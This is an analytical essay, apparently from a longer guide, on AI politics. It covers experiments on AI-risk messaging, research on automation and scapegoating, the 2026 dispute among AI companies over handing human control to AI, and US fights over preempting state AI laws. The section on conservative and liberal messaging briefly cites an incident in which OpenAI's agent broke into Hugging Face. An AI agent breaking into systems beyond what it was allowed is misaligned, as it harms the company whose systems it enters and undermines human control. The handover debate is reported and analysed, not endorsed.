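The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, on a scale from 1 to 5. They did not consistently lower ratings of present harms, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by an amount small enough to be chance in the third. Participants in the third experiment thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they read.

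One result came close to supporting the critics. In the second experiment, the catastrophe headlines lowered people's rating of how serious present harms would be by 0.42 points on a scale from 1 to 10. This just missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of hypotheses. The third experiment had larger groups and found a slight change in the opposite direction, so the earlier result may well have been chance.

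The experiments are good evidence that a person can worry about both dangers at once, but weaker evidence about legislatures and funders, whose limited time and money also concerned the critics. Hoes and Gilardi also gave some participants a petition on responsible AI development, but their article focuses on beliefs.

### Which harms people find most compelling

Campaigners often cite *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. The researchers came from the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and openly wanted to mobilise public support for regulation.

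In October 2025, 1,063 Americans took the test online. In each of 15 rounds, they saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Extinction was the lowest-scoring theme overall and ranked last or second-to-last in most groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Forcing people to choose between messages is a good way to rank ones they might otherwise all rate highly, but it can't show whether any of them works. Suppose a message about jobs would persuade 12 more people in every 100 to sign a petition, and a message about extinction would persuade 10 more. The extinction message could still come last by a wide margin in a forced choice, even though it was nearly as effective. The test by Trippenbach and colleagues measures which messages people prefer, although they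 present it as evidence of what drives action. It had no control group and gave people nothing to sign.

### Which harms people will act on

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action. In a preregistered, randomised trial in March 2026, it measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act on various AI harms after reading about them. On the lab's index, environmental harms scored 100, job loss 58, harms to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

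Environmental harms score 100 on the index because reading about them increased willingness to act the most. The scores are not percentages of people, so extinction's score of 14 doesn't mean that 14 per cent would act on it. If the scores are proportional to the effects, and reading about environmental harms made 10 more people in every 100 willing to act, then reading about extinction made 1.4 more willing. If the environmental text made only 2 more people in every 100 willing to act, the whole ranking fits within 2 percentage points, and a campaigner could reasonably ignore most of it.

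More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study. Signing is better evidence of action than a stated intention, but the figure combines all participants, so it does not show which harm persuaded them.

The lab had used Manifund, a site where donors choose projects to support, to ask for money for its message experiments. It promised to advise at least two AI advocacy organisations on their messages. Its donors over the previous year included the Joseph Rowntree Foundation and the Climate Emergency Fund. Researchers who know climate movements well might unintentionally write a more vivid text about water and power than about extinction, and preregistration would not prevent this.

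Job loss ranked first in the American test but well behind the environment in the British trial. The results may not conflict, because the environment was not among the six themes in the American test. The countries also differ, and calling a message compelling takes less commitment than offering to act on it.

Another explanation is that people who think they should respond to automation by retraining have little reason to write to a legislator. In a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, Seismic found that 57 per cent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs. But people in its focus groups rarely connected the danger to their own jobs with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

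The issue that most makes people see AI as a threat can also differ from the one that makes them most willing to act. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a report on a London protest, mentions another Social Change Lab finding, that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. Environmental harms still came first when the lab measured willingness to act.

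### From intentions to signatures

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how far intentions overstate action. The researchers surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024, with funding from the Italian province of Bolzano. Participants read either no statement or an invented politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about the economic effects of AI and automation. They could then choose one of three matching petitions to support, and at the end of the survey they could follow a link to sign it on Change.org.

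Almost 43 per cent said they intended to sign a petition, but only about 3 per cent did. The much higher rate in Social Change Lab's trial may be due more to how easy it was to sign than to the messages.

Among people who read no statement, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 points and the balanced one by 4, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. A campaigner who measured only policy preferences would have called the pessimistic statement a success, but none of the statements made people more willing to act. Willingness to sign a petition fell by about 3 points among people who read the optimistic or balanced statement, and Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation overall.

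The researchers also tested whether the statements divided people, and found that they brought opinions closer together. The pessimistic statement had more effect on people who were initially hopeful about the technology, and the optimistic statement on those who were initially gloomy. Support for the two one-sided petitions fell. Battiston and colleagues suggest that this may be why parties, which look for issues that divide voters, have made little use of AI as an issue.

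Some of this convergence would probably happen with any persuasive text, because a person who already expects the worst can't become much more pessimistic. The invented politician also had no party, and participants read randomly assigned statements. In an election, optimists would mostly hear optimistic speeches from politicians they already liked. The experiment is therefore evidence that the arguments themselves don't push people apart, but parties could still do so once they adopt them.

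### Messages for conservatives and liberals

Campaigners have tried to find messages that work with both conservatives and liberals. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each sentence.

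The July script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of OpenAI's agent breaking into Hugging Face, which most participants had never heard of. Many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

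The comparison is suggestive, but Engagious changed more than the story. In the August script, it also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. Engagious compared two rounds of focus groups held weeks apart, so the August groups may also have been easier to persuade. It does not report the number of participants or name a client in its summary. Engagious also wrote the opposing, techno-optimistic script, whose arguments it judged weak, and an AI company might have written a better one.

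Participants supported six specific measures, including incident reports and a way to shut AI down in a crisis, whether or not they feared catastrophe. Conservatives disliked the idea of "more regulation" but reluctantly accepted particular rules. This fits the national polls, in which the parties were closer on specific tests than on how much government should regulate. The results also suggest a sponsor who wants conservative votes for a shutdown rule may not need to convince anyone that AI could end the world.

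Other evidence supports using real incidents. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a story about harm from AI. Stories about identifiable victims raised concern more than stories built on statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. Concern rose after every story, though some of the rise may come from answering the same questions twice. Extinction is hard to describe this way because it has no victims yet. The Hugging Face break-in at least gave Engagious a named company and a sequence of events to describe.

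Diffusion's *UK AI Compass* claims that some language about AI works for both Reform and Green voters. The claim rests on a YouGov survey of 2,911 British adults and five focus groups, conducted in partnership with the Minderoo Foundation. The survey sample is large enough to show that both groups of voters like a phrase, but because they are only part of the sample, it is much too small to show that the phrase affects them equally.

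### Preferences about the rules themselves

Researchers can also vary the rule instead of the message. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. They gave each person nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international.

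People chose proposals aimed at safety about 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation (roughly 56 per cent of the time against 44). Both proposals had the same aim in about 43 per cent of the pairs, which pulls these figures towards 50 per cent. When the aims differed, people must have chosen safety about 60 per cent of the time. They also preferred governments to firms and international to national rules, but these preferences were only about a quarter as strong, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules.

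Left-wing and right-wing respondents did not differ in their preferences, although Lundgren and Tallberg had predicted that people on the left would favour government rules more strongly. Their measure of ideology covered income equality, public ownership and the responsibilities of government, and they combined respondents from seven countries, so the result does not rule out a gap between American parties. Preferences did differ by social position, with people who had high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favouring safety less strongly than everyone else.

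The proposals did not mention who would pay, the issue that divided the public from the developer in the earlier worked example. Someone who picks safety over innovation in a survey might choose differently if the safer rule meant a more expensive product or a lost job.

People who thought AI was risky preferred safety more strongly. This doesn't prove that a frightening message would make people want stricter rules, because people who already distrust technology may both fear AI and favour safety. Battiston and colleagues' experiment with a pessimistic statement is better evidence of such an effect, although the statement was about the economy, not catastrophe.

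### Which experiments could have detected division

Rearranging the formula above gives the smallest division that each sample could reliably detect. The estimates below assume two political groups of equal size and a yes-or-no question to which about half of people say yes. Real groups are rarely equal in size, which makes division harder to detect.

| Experiment | Comparison | Smallest detectable difference in effect between the two groups |
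|---|---|---|
| Battiston and colleagues | Pessimistic statement or none | 7 points |
| Diffusion | Two messages, if half the sample saw each | 10 points |
| Hoes and Gilardi, third experiment | Catastrophe headlines or none | 11 points |
| Social Change Lab | Two harms, if the trial had the eight conditions in the funding application | 19 points |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | No control group | Preferences only |
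| Engagious | Two rounds of focus groups | Too informal to estimate |

All four samples with an estimate were large enough to detect the effect of a message that raised support by 10 points in one party and lowered it by 10 in the other, but probably too small to detect a milder division. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, the pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points on average. That sample was large enough to reliably detect division only if the statement raised demand by about 10 points in one half of the participants and about 3 in the other.

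Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment is better suited to finding political differences, because each person made nine choices. But it compares what groups prefer, so it can't show whether a message would increase the differences between them. When a consultant says a message has no partisan effect, a campaigner should therefore ask how large an effect the test could have missed.

### Whether to lead with extinction

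Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners not to lead with extinction when addressing the public. They argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. They contrast the low number of internet searches for "AI extinction" with the surge of interest in teenagers who killed themselves after conversations with chatbots.

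This explanation does not fit all of their evidence. They cite polls in which about 60 per cent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, so most people can evidently bear to think about it. But people rank AI below problems such as war and unemployment. Olson's reasoning about large groups offers another explanation for the public's inaction, and a better message would not change it.

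Protest numbers are a poor test of the message for the same reason. The London march drew about 300 people at its peak, according to Transformer, while a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. The Pennsylvanians were responding to a nearby site and a decision they could influence. Extinction was also only one of the marchers' concerns. Some were illustrators worried about their livelihoods, and many mentioned data centres and water.

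Some campaigners propose to recruit people through present harms and introduce extinction later, much as Engagious' script does. Whether this works depends on how many recruits stay. In a hypothetical example, a campaign about data centres recruits 5,000 people and one about extinction recruits 1,000. If 10 per cent of the first group and 80 per cent of the second go on to campaign for testing frontier models, the data-centre campaign produces 500 campaigners and the extinction campaign produces 800. The data-centre campaign would produce more only if over 16 per cent of its recruits did so. None of these experiments followed people for long enough to estimate that share.

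Many members may well leave once their own concern is met. Someone who joined to stop a data centre has what they wanted once the council refuses permission, and a parent may be satisfied with age checks. People who joined because they fear extinction are more likely to notice if a bill does nothing to reduce that risk. But an organisation built around local harms could still have members, money and experience when a frontier safety bill needs support, as unions do now.

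The case for talking about extinction is stronger with legislators. A campaign has to persuade far fewer people, and a single legislator can introduce a bill. Part of their job is to prepare for disasters that voters rarely think about, as Congress did with earthquakes in 1977. ControlAI, a campaign group with three full-time staff, used the extinction message in briefings to British parliamentarians and persuaded more than a hundred of them, from several parties, to support AI safety measures publicly.

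That is a lot of support for three people to win, but it does not show that extinction was the best message. ControlAI had no comparison group of parliamentarians who heard about children or jobs instead. Those who agreed to a meeting may already have been sympathetic, and a politician gives up little by signing a statement. Campaigners who favour focusing on present harms also argue that a safety law needs an organised public to defend it from lobbyists after it passes. The two approaches are compatible, since Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that hearing about extinction makes people care less about present harms.

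There are too few legislators for an experiment to detect small differences between messages. Even if all 650 members of the House of Commons took part, with half hearing a message about extinction and half hearing one about children, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of 11 points or more. To show that the choice of message divided two parties of equal size, its effect would have to differ between them by about 22 points. Campaigners could learn more by recording which message each member heard and then checking who proposed an amendment, asked a question in Parliament or voted against their party.

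## Judging whether a common threat unites people or finds them a scapegoat

Some people hope that AI will lead people of every party, race and country to see themselves as one group, which no campaign message has done. In September 2026, Sam Altman said OpenAI belonged to that group, as Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. This hope goes further than Beck's claim that some dangers threaten rich and poor alike, because people can share a danger without feeling loyal to one another. They may instead look for a scapegoat, a person or group to blame for harm that mostly has another cause.

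### Sherif's summer camp

The best-known evidence for the hope that a common threat will unite people comes from a 1954 camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma. The social psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues took 22 boys there, all about 11 or 12 and strangers to one another, and kept them in two separate groups for roughly a week. The groups, who called themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles, then competed for prizes. Soon they were trading insults, burning flags and raiding each other's cabins.

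Shared meals and films did not calm the boys. The researchers, posing as camp staff, then arranged problems that the two groups had to solve together. The researchers interfered with the water supply, a food truck would not start, and a film cost more than either group could pay alone. The boys went back to quarrelling after the first joint effort, but the hostility faded over several days, and most of them chose to go home on one bus. Sherif called these shared aims superordinate goals.

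At an earlier camp, in 1949, Sherif had reduced hostility by having rival groups play together against an outside team. He distrusted this method because uniting two groups against a third creates a larger conflict. Keeping AI systems under control resembles starting the stalled truck at his later camp, since it needs work from people who dislike each other. Framing AI risk as "humans against machines" is closer to the match against the outside team.

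Critics have pointed out that the researchers created both the hostility and the conditions that ended it. The psychologist Michael Billig argued that the staff were a third group, with power over the other two. Gina Perry's book *The Lost Boys* (2018) describes an earlier camp experiment, which Sherif abandoned in 1953. The boys there had made friends before the staff divided them. They stayed friendly despite provocation and came to suspect the staff. The Oklahoma experiment had only 22 boys and no comparison camp, so it shows that shared work can reconcile enemies, but not that it usually does. The 1953 boys are also encouraging because they blamed the people who were actually responsible.

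Later psychologists thought that people might not need a joint task. In 1954 Gordon Allport noted that everyone belongs to groups of increasing size, from the family up to humanity. Samuel Gaertner, John Dovidio and colleagues developed this into the common ingroup identity model, in which prejudice falls when people come to see "us and them" as "we".

### Robots and prejudice

In *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) tested whether robots could reduce prejudice between groups of people. They reasoned that a Christian and a Muslim seem more alike next to a machine. They report 3,312 participants in six studies, but the samples they describe add up to 3,022.

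| Study | People | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 181 | Anxiety about robots and prejudice against other groups | People more anxious about robots were slightly less prejudiced |
| 2 | 323 | An article on robots taking jobs, or one calling this largely a myth | Readers of the robot article were anxious about 12% of the human groups listed, against 17% |
| 3 | 599 | Rating members of other groups as in-laws, doctors or leaders, with or without a robot on the list | Ratings 7.7 points higher (out of 100) with the robot |
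| 4 | 729 | Sharing out bonuses in an imagined community, with or without robot workers | The gap between White and Black workers was $1.29 with robots and $4.67 without |
| 5 | 583 | Writing about robot workers, or about breakfast or an anxious moment | People who wrote about robots identified with one more human group out of 12, but were no less prejudiced overall |
| 6 | 607 | A prompt about robots marrying people and running for office, or a neutral one | Ratings of other groups 5.2 points higher after the robot prompt |

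The bonus game is the most persuasive of these, because participants had to divide a fixed budget. The average bonus was about $100, and the gap between White and Black workers fell from nearly 5 per cent of that to just over 1 per cent. The money was imaginary, though, and the smaller change for Asian workers could have been due to chance.

The higher ratings in Study 3 have a less hopeful explanation, which is that almost anyone seems more acceptable as a son-in-law when compared with a humanoid robot. Participants did not rate members of their own group, so the comparison may have raised their opinion of everyone equally without narrowing the gap between groups. In Study 6, the prompt asked people to consider how they might feel about other humans if robots became common, which strongly hinted at the expected answer.

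The method may partly explain the result of Study 1. Before their main analysis, the researchers subtracted each person's average answer from all of that person's answers. Suppose two people both rate their anxiety about four human groups at 3, but one rates robots at 3 and the other rates them at 7. If these were their only answers, the subtraction would give the person who fears robots a score of −0.8 for each human group and the other person a score of 0. The person who fears robots would look less prejudiced, although both gave the same answers about people.

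Study 5 had the best comparison groups and found no overall effect on prejudice. Jackson and colleagues suspect that an absorbing new sorting task weakened the effect. When they combined their studies, the effect was small. A randomly chosen person who had been reminded of robots would be less prejudiced than a randomly chosen person who had not about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

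They also collected data from 37 countries, which suggested the opposite. Explicit prejudice increased more in the countries that had automated fastest over 42 years, and rising unemployment explained part of the link.

### Automation and hostility to immigrants

Gamez-Djokic and Waytz (2020), in *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration*, reached a much darker conclusion from 12 studies of 31,581 people. Seven of the studies used American and European surveys from 1986 to 2017. People who thought automation harmed workers also tended to have more negative attitudes to immigrants. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for political ideology and for worries about unions, inflation and jobs moving overseas, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?*

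Four more studies linked concern about automation with support for stricter immigration policies. People worried about automation tended to see immigrants as a threat to their livelihoods and their values. In the last study, participants imagined a company cutting costs, either by restructuring or by introducing technology that would do many of its workers' tasks. They chose what percentage of each kind of worker to lay off, and they laid off a higher percentage of immigrants when the company was introducing technology.

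The surveys cannot show that fear of automation causes hostility to immigrants, since a person who dislikes change may dislike both. The layoff experiment is better evidence of causation, but participants may have assumed that immigrants did the jobs that were easiest to automate.

Other data suggest that people blame foreigners for the effects of automation. In a national survey during the 2016 American election, workers in jobs at high risk of automation were more opposed to immigration and free trade. This was true even in jobs such as teaching and waiting tables, which imports hardly affect. Only three of 3,650 answers about the country's most important problem mentioned automation or technology. Another study, summarised by the Institute for the Future of Work, found that attitudes to migration were much more closely linked to the risk of automation than to the risk of offshoring.

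*Restrict foreigners, not robots* (Wu, 2023) reports an experiment in which reminders that technology was displacing workers made Republicans more likely to want tighter limits on immigration and Democrats more likely to want higher tariffs. Respondents remained reluctant to restrict the technology itself. Respondents in each party apparently chose a foreign target that they already found acceptable.

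Baobao Zhang, then a political scientist at MIT, found no such shift in three studies that told people automation threatened far more jobs than immigration or trade did. Their views on immigration and trade stayed the same, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear*, and they did not become keener on retraining programmes. This is evidence against the hope that explaining the real cause will remove a scapegoat, and also against the idea that any mention of automation turns people against immigrants.

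Zhang's result and Wu's may be compatible if the parties react differently. Suppose a reminder raises support for immigration limits by 6 points among Republicans and has no effect on an equal number of Democrats. The average would rise by only 3 points, and a study would need about 4,400 people in each experimental group to detect that reliably.

People may also prefer tariffs to limits on machines even when they know why jobs were lost. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021), in *Why Populists Neglect Automation*, argue that economic nationalists want their country to be self-sufficient, so they object more to imports than to machines invented at home, which replace workers but make the country stronger. In their experiment, Americans read a news article about layoffs at a car plant. Readers leaned more towards unemployment benefits and similar help when American technology had replaced the workers,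 and more towards tariffs when the jobs had gone abroad. If the technology was foreign, they moved back towards restrictions. This would give politicians a reason to campaign on trade. By April 2020, Donald Trump had used the words "trade" or "tariff" in at least 528 tweets, and "automation", "robot" or "technology" in 29.

### What might reconcile the findings

Jackson and colleagues suggest that a machine's form affects how people respond to it. A humanoid robot reminds people of what humans have in common because it looks like a member of another group, whereas a self-checkout till looks like an economic trend, which may lead people to compete with one another. They add that workers who do not know they lost their jobs to a machine may blame immigrants.

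Their bonus game and the layoff experiment fit the suggestion about form. The robots in the game had photographs and worked beside people, whereas the technology in the layoff scenario was anonymous. But everyone in the game had a job and a basic salary, while participants in the layoff experiment had to decide who would lose their job. Perhaps people are generous towards other groups when new machines don't make anyone poorer, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which explanation is right.

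Knowing the cause of a threat does not seem to be enough to stop people from scapegoating. Jackson and colleagues' Study 2 and Wu's experiment both told people that machines were taking jobs. Prejudice fell slightly in Jackson and colleagues' study, but demand for immigration limits rose among Republicans in Wu's. This may be because Jackson and colleagues asked about feelings and neighbours, while Wu asked about policy. Someone can be happy to live next door to an immigrant and still want fewer immigrants competing for work, and their view on policy matters more in a dispute over rules.

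Most of this research predates ChatGPT, and today's AI does not fit either category well. A chatbot has a name and holds conversations, like a humanoid robot. But it has no body, and many workers will meet it as software their employer has bought, more like the checkout till. Later work by Feng Yu and colleagues, described in PsyPost's *As robots threaten our jobs and identity people seek comfort*, gives some reason for pessimism. Exposure to highly capable robots reduced people's sense of mastery, which increased their desire for well-defined social rankings. People who want a clearer hierarchy seem unlikely to start treating all humans as equals.

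A useful replication would describe the same AI system to some people as a named rival and to others as an economic trend. Half the people in each condition would also read about immigrants looking for work. The researchers would ask all participants about their own group and other groups, and then ask whom they blamed, with AI companies among the possible answers.

An analyst can check whether the remedy people demand would address the cause of the harm. Limits on immigration would not stop automation, so a worker who demands them in response to automation has probably found a scapegoat. AI companies are different because they build the systems and could change them. People may blame these companies too much, but the companies can at least act on a demand to slow down.

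### The London march

The London march of early 2026 brought together people with very different complaints about AI. PauseAI, which wants a pause in frontier development, organised it with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to make legally binding decisions about AI. Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Pull the Plug, also co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Transformer reported that Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, told the marchers that they did not agree on everything but had all reached the same conclusion, "slow down".

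The march was closer to a coalition against some companies than to humanity uniting against machines. The marchers walked past the offices of OpenAI, Meta, DeepMind and Google, and outside Meta they shouted "no" when asked whether they trusted the technology giants to protect their jobs, data and children. One speaker, Rachael Kent, who had won a legal case against Apple over its app-store prices, talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Opposing the companies was not scapegoating in the sense used here, because they could carry out the marchers' main demand.

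People agreed on slowing AI down, but that was only part of what they wanted. One musician proposed licensing legitimate uses of AI. An illustrator had made a flag that called AI "the thief of everything", but a pause in training new models would not remove illustrators' work from existing ones. Companies could exploit these differences by paying artists and giving safety campaigners nothing.

If members kept turning up for one another's causes after winning their own, that would be evidence of a common identity. The London march offered a small sign of this, with support from Global Action Plan, a group that coordinated protests against data centres across Britain that weekend. PauseAI's protest the previous summer had drawn only a few dozen people, so cooperation may also have increased the turnout. But people who blame immigrants for their own job losses had little reason to come, so the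 march is better evidence about activists than about workers.

### The November quarrel over human control

In the autumn, a debate about humans and machines became a dispute between companies. *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (The Harvard Crimson, 2026) reports that Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, spoke to a Harvard audience in October. He said the industry had silently accepted a future in which machines replace humans as the driving force of society, because people thought it inevitable rather than good. On 18 November OpenAI published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were Ball's own.

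Other executives soon used similar language. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, Altman said that curing cancer in return for losing "all agency and control" was a terrible sales pitch, and on 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, rejected a "handover" of society to AI, though neither named a rival.

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published three days later, Mills (2026) presented such remarks as aimed at Anthropic. Unnamed sources had told Mills that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also quoted an old Anthropic slide describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Dario Amodei had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI.

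Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, though Axios stood by its report. He opposed letting AI govern but had mixed views about letting it complete whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. According to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026), Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him.

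The two sides' commercial interests differed more clearly than their stated positions. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, points out that Altman's comments resembled Amodei's, and both companies sell systems that take over more and more human work. Anthropic had listed its shares the week before, and on the day of the quarrel they dipped below their price on the first day of trading. A rival could gain if customers and politicians came to see Anthropic as the company on the machines' side.

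The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, thought the criticism came largely from OpenAI, but this is an outsider's interpretation. Mills reports that some AI leaders were privately frustrated by talk of handing over decisions because they feared it was feeding a public backlash. If so, they would have had a motive to distance themselves from such talk whether or not they hoped to hurt Anthropic.

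A contest between humans and machines is also awkward to use in politics, because machines have no votes to lose and no share price. Anyone trying to win support with it needs human opponents who supposedly favour the machines. In Schattschneider's terms, the line of conflict shifted until it divided companies, and it could shift again to divide parties. That same week Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, said that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

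Anthropic was partly a scapegoat. Ball told Mills that it was extremely common for people in AI safety circles to expect a handover, so it was unfair to treat this belief as peculiar to one company. But the criticism had some basis. When Anthropic prepared to sell its shares, it told investors that Claude had written more than 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September and that each version speeds up work on the next. Amodei accepted that this process might need limits but did not say where they should be.

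Wang's and Altman's remarks contained no remedy that would have restrained either company. OpenAI proposed one on 30 November, when it published its plan for shared limits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes human control as "both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to place limits" on superintelligence, so a company can adopt the slogan whether it wants to speed up or slow down. Its position on a specific restriction, such as Amodei's proposed wait before a company uses a new model to build the next one, is more informative because accepting the rule would mean having to give up some speed for the sake of human control.

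## Analysing disputes in which governments are the opposing sides

California and the US federal government can disagree over which of them may require frontier developers to test their models. The same requirement can also cause a dispute between the United States and China over which country benefits from it. Unlike companies and unions, governments can sometimes claim the authority to decide the matter themselves. They also represent groups that disagree with one another, so an analyst has to examine the divisions within each government before treating it as one side.

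### The fight over state AI laws

In 2025, Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to Trump's tax and spending bill. States that passed such laws would have lost access to $500 million for broadband and AI infrastructure, according to Eichen and colleagues, and 17 Republican governors opposed the moratorium. On 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Probably fewer than 99 senators cared about state power, because nobody gained by defending the provision once it was sure to fail.

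Republican lawmakers were circulating similar language again by November, as Quinlan (2025) reports in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of 11 December, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), set up a team of Justice Department lawyers solely to challenge state AI laws in court. States whose rules the administration judged "onerous" would also lose some federal broadband money.

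A president cannot repeal a state law by order, but he can make it harder for the state to keep. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override laws like Colorado's. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC denied the commission had that power. Colorado replaced its law before any court had ruled on the federal challenge, so the legal argument remains untested.

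The White House asked Congress for a lasting solution in March 2026. Its framework would stop states from regulating AI development or punishing developers for other people's crimes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). States would keep their general laws on fraud and child protection, and local authorities would still decide where data centres go. A law on those terms would probably have overridden SB 53, but Delhi Township could still have refused its data centre.

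### Why each side prefers its venue

State legislatures introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. Suppose campaigners have a 10 per cent chance of passing a strict testing law in any one legislature. If they try only in Congress, they will probably fail. If they try in 20 states, and the results are independent, they have an 88 per cent chance of winning at least once. A law in one large state may change how a company tests a model it sells everywhere. The industry would have to win all 20 contests to prevent such a law, so it has good reason to prefer a single contest.

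Companies also have an argument for federal preemption that doesn't depend on wanting weak rules. CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, complained at a December panel that some state laws require websites to check users' ages while restricting the data they need to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA's estimate of the benefits is less persuasive. The association expects preemption to save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) points out that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, based on the assumption that AI would be adopted faster.

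OpenAI's proposal for a "reverse federalism" offers a way to separate the two motives. It would write the main state laws, including SB 53, into federal law and then preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. A company that makes this offer can evidently accept the existing duties, and it would gain protection from whatever California or New York might add next.

Dean Ball, who was working for OpenAI by October, gave the strongest argument for deciding the rules at the federal level. In a June exchange quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, Ball wrote that national security risks from an expensive technology sold worldwide are plainly a federal responsibility. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, partly agrees. He told the December panel that the federal government should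 handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states handle fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. But he has also written a frontier safety bill for Utah because he doesn't expect Congress to act soon.

Delay in Congress helps the states. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, said in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because each new state law gives more residents and officials something to lose if Congress overrides it.

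### Why preemption splits both parties

Fiefia's bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, much as SB 53 does. A Utah House committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it failed there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Four months later Fiefia defeated a sitting senator in a Republican primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5. AI may have had little to do with that result, but opposing the White House on it evidently did not stop him from winning.

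Republicans who want to help business and beat China tend to favour preemption. Other Republicans distrust large technology companies, worry about chatbots and children, or believe that states should govern themselves. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee helped to defeat Trump's first attempt at preemption, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) reports that Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, would welcome a strong federal law but wants states to keep their powers until one exists.

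State legislators of any party also have their own reason to oppose preemption, because it takes power from them. In June, 203 legislators from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze on state AI laws. The freeze was part of the Great American AI Act, which Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte drafted together, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

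That draft divided Democrats. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft offered twice-yearly audits of frontier developers in return for the freeze, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. Some Democrats may have thought that, as the minority party, they had to accept preemption to get any federal law. Democrats from states with strong laws of their own had more to lose from the trade.

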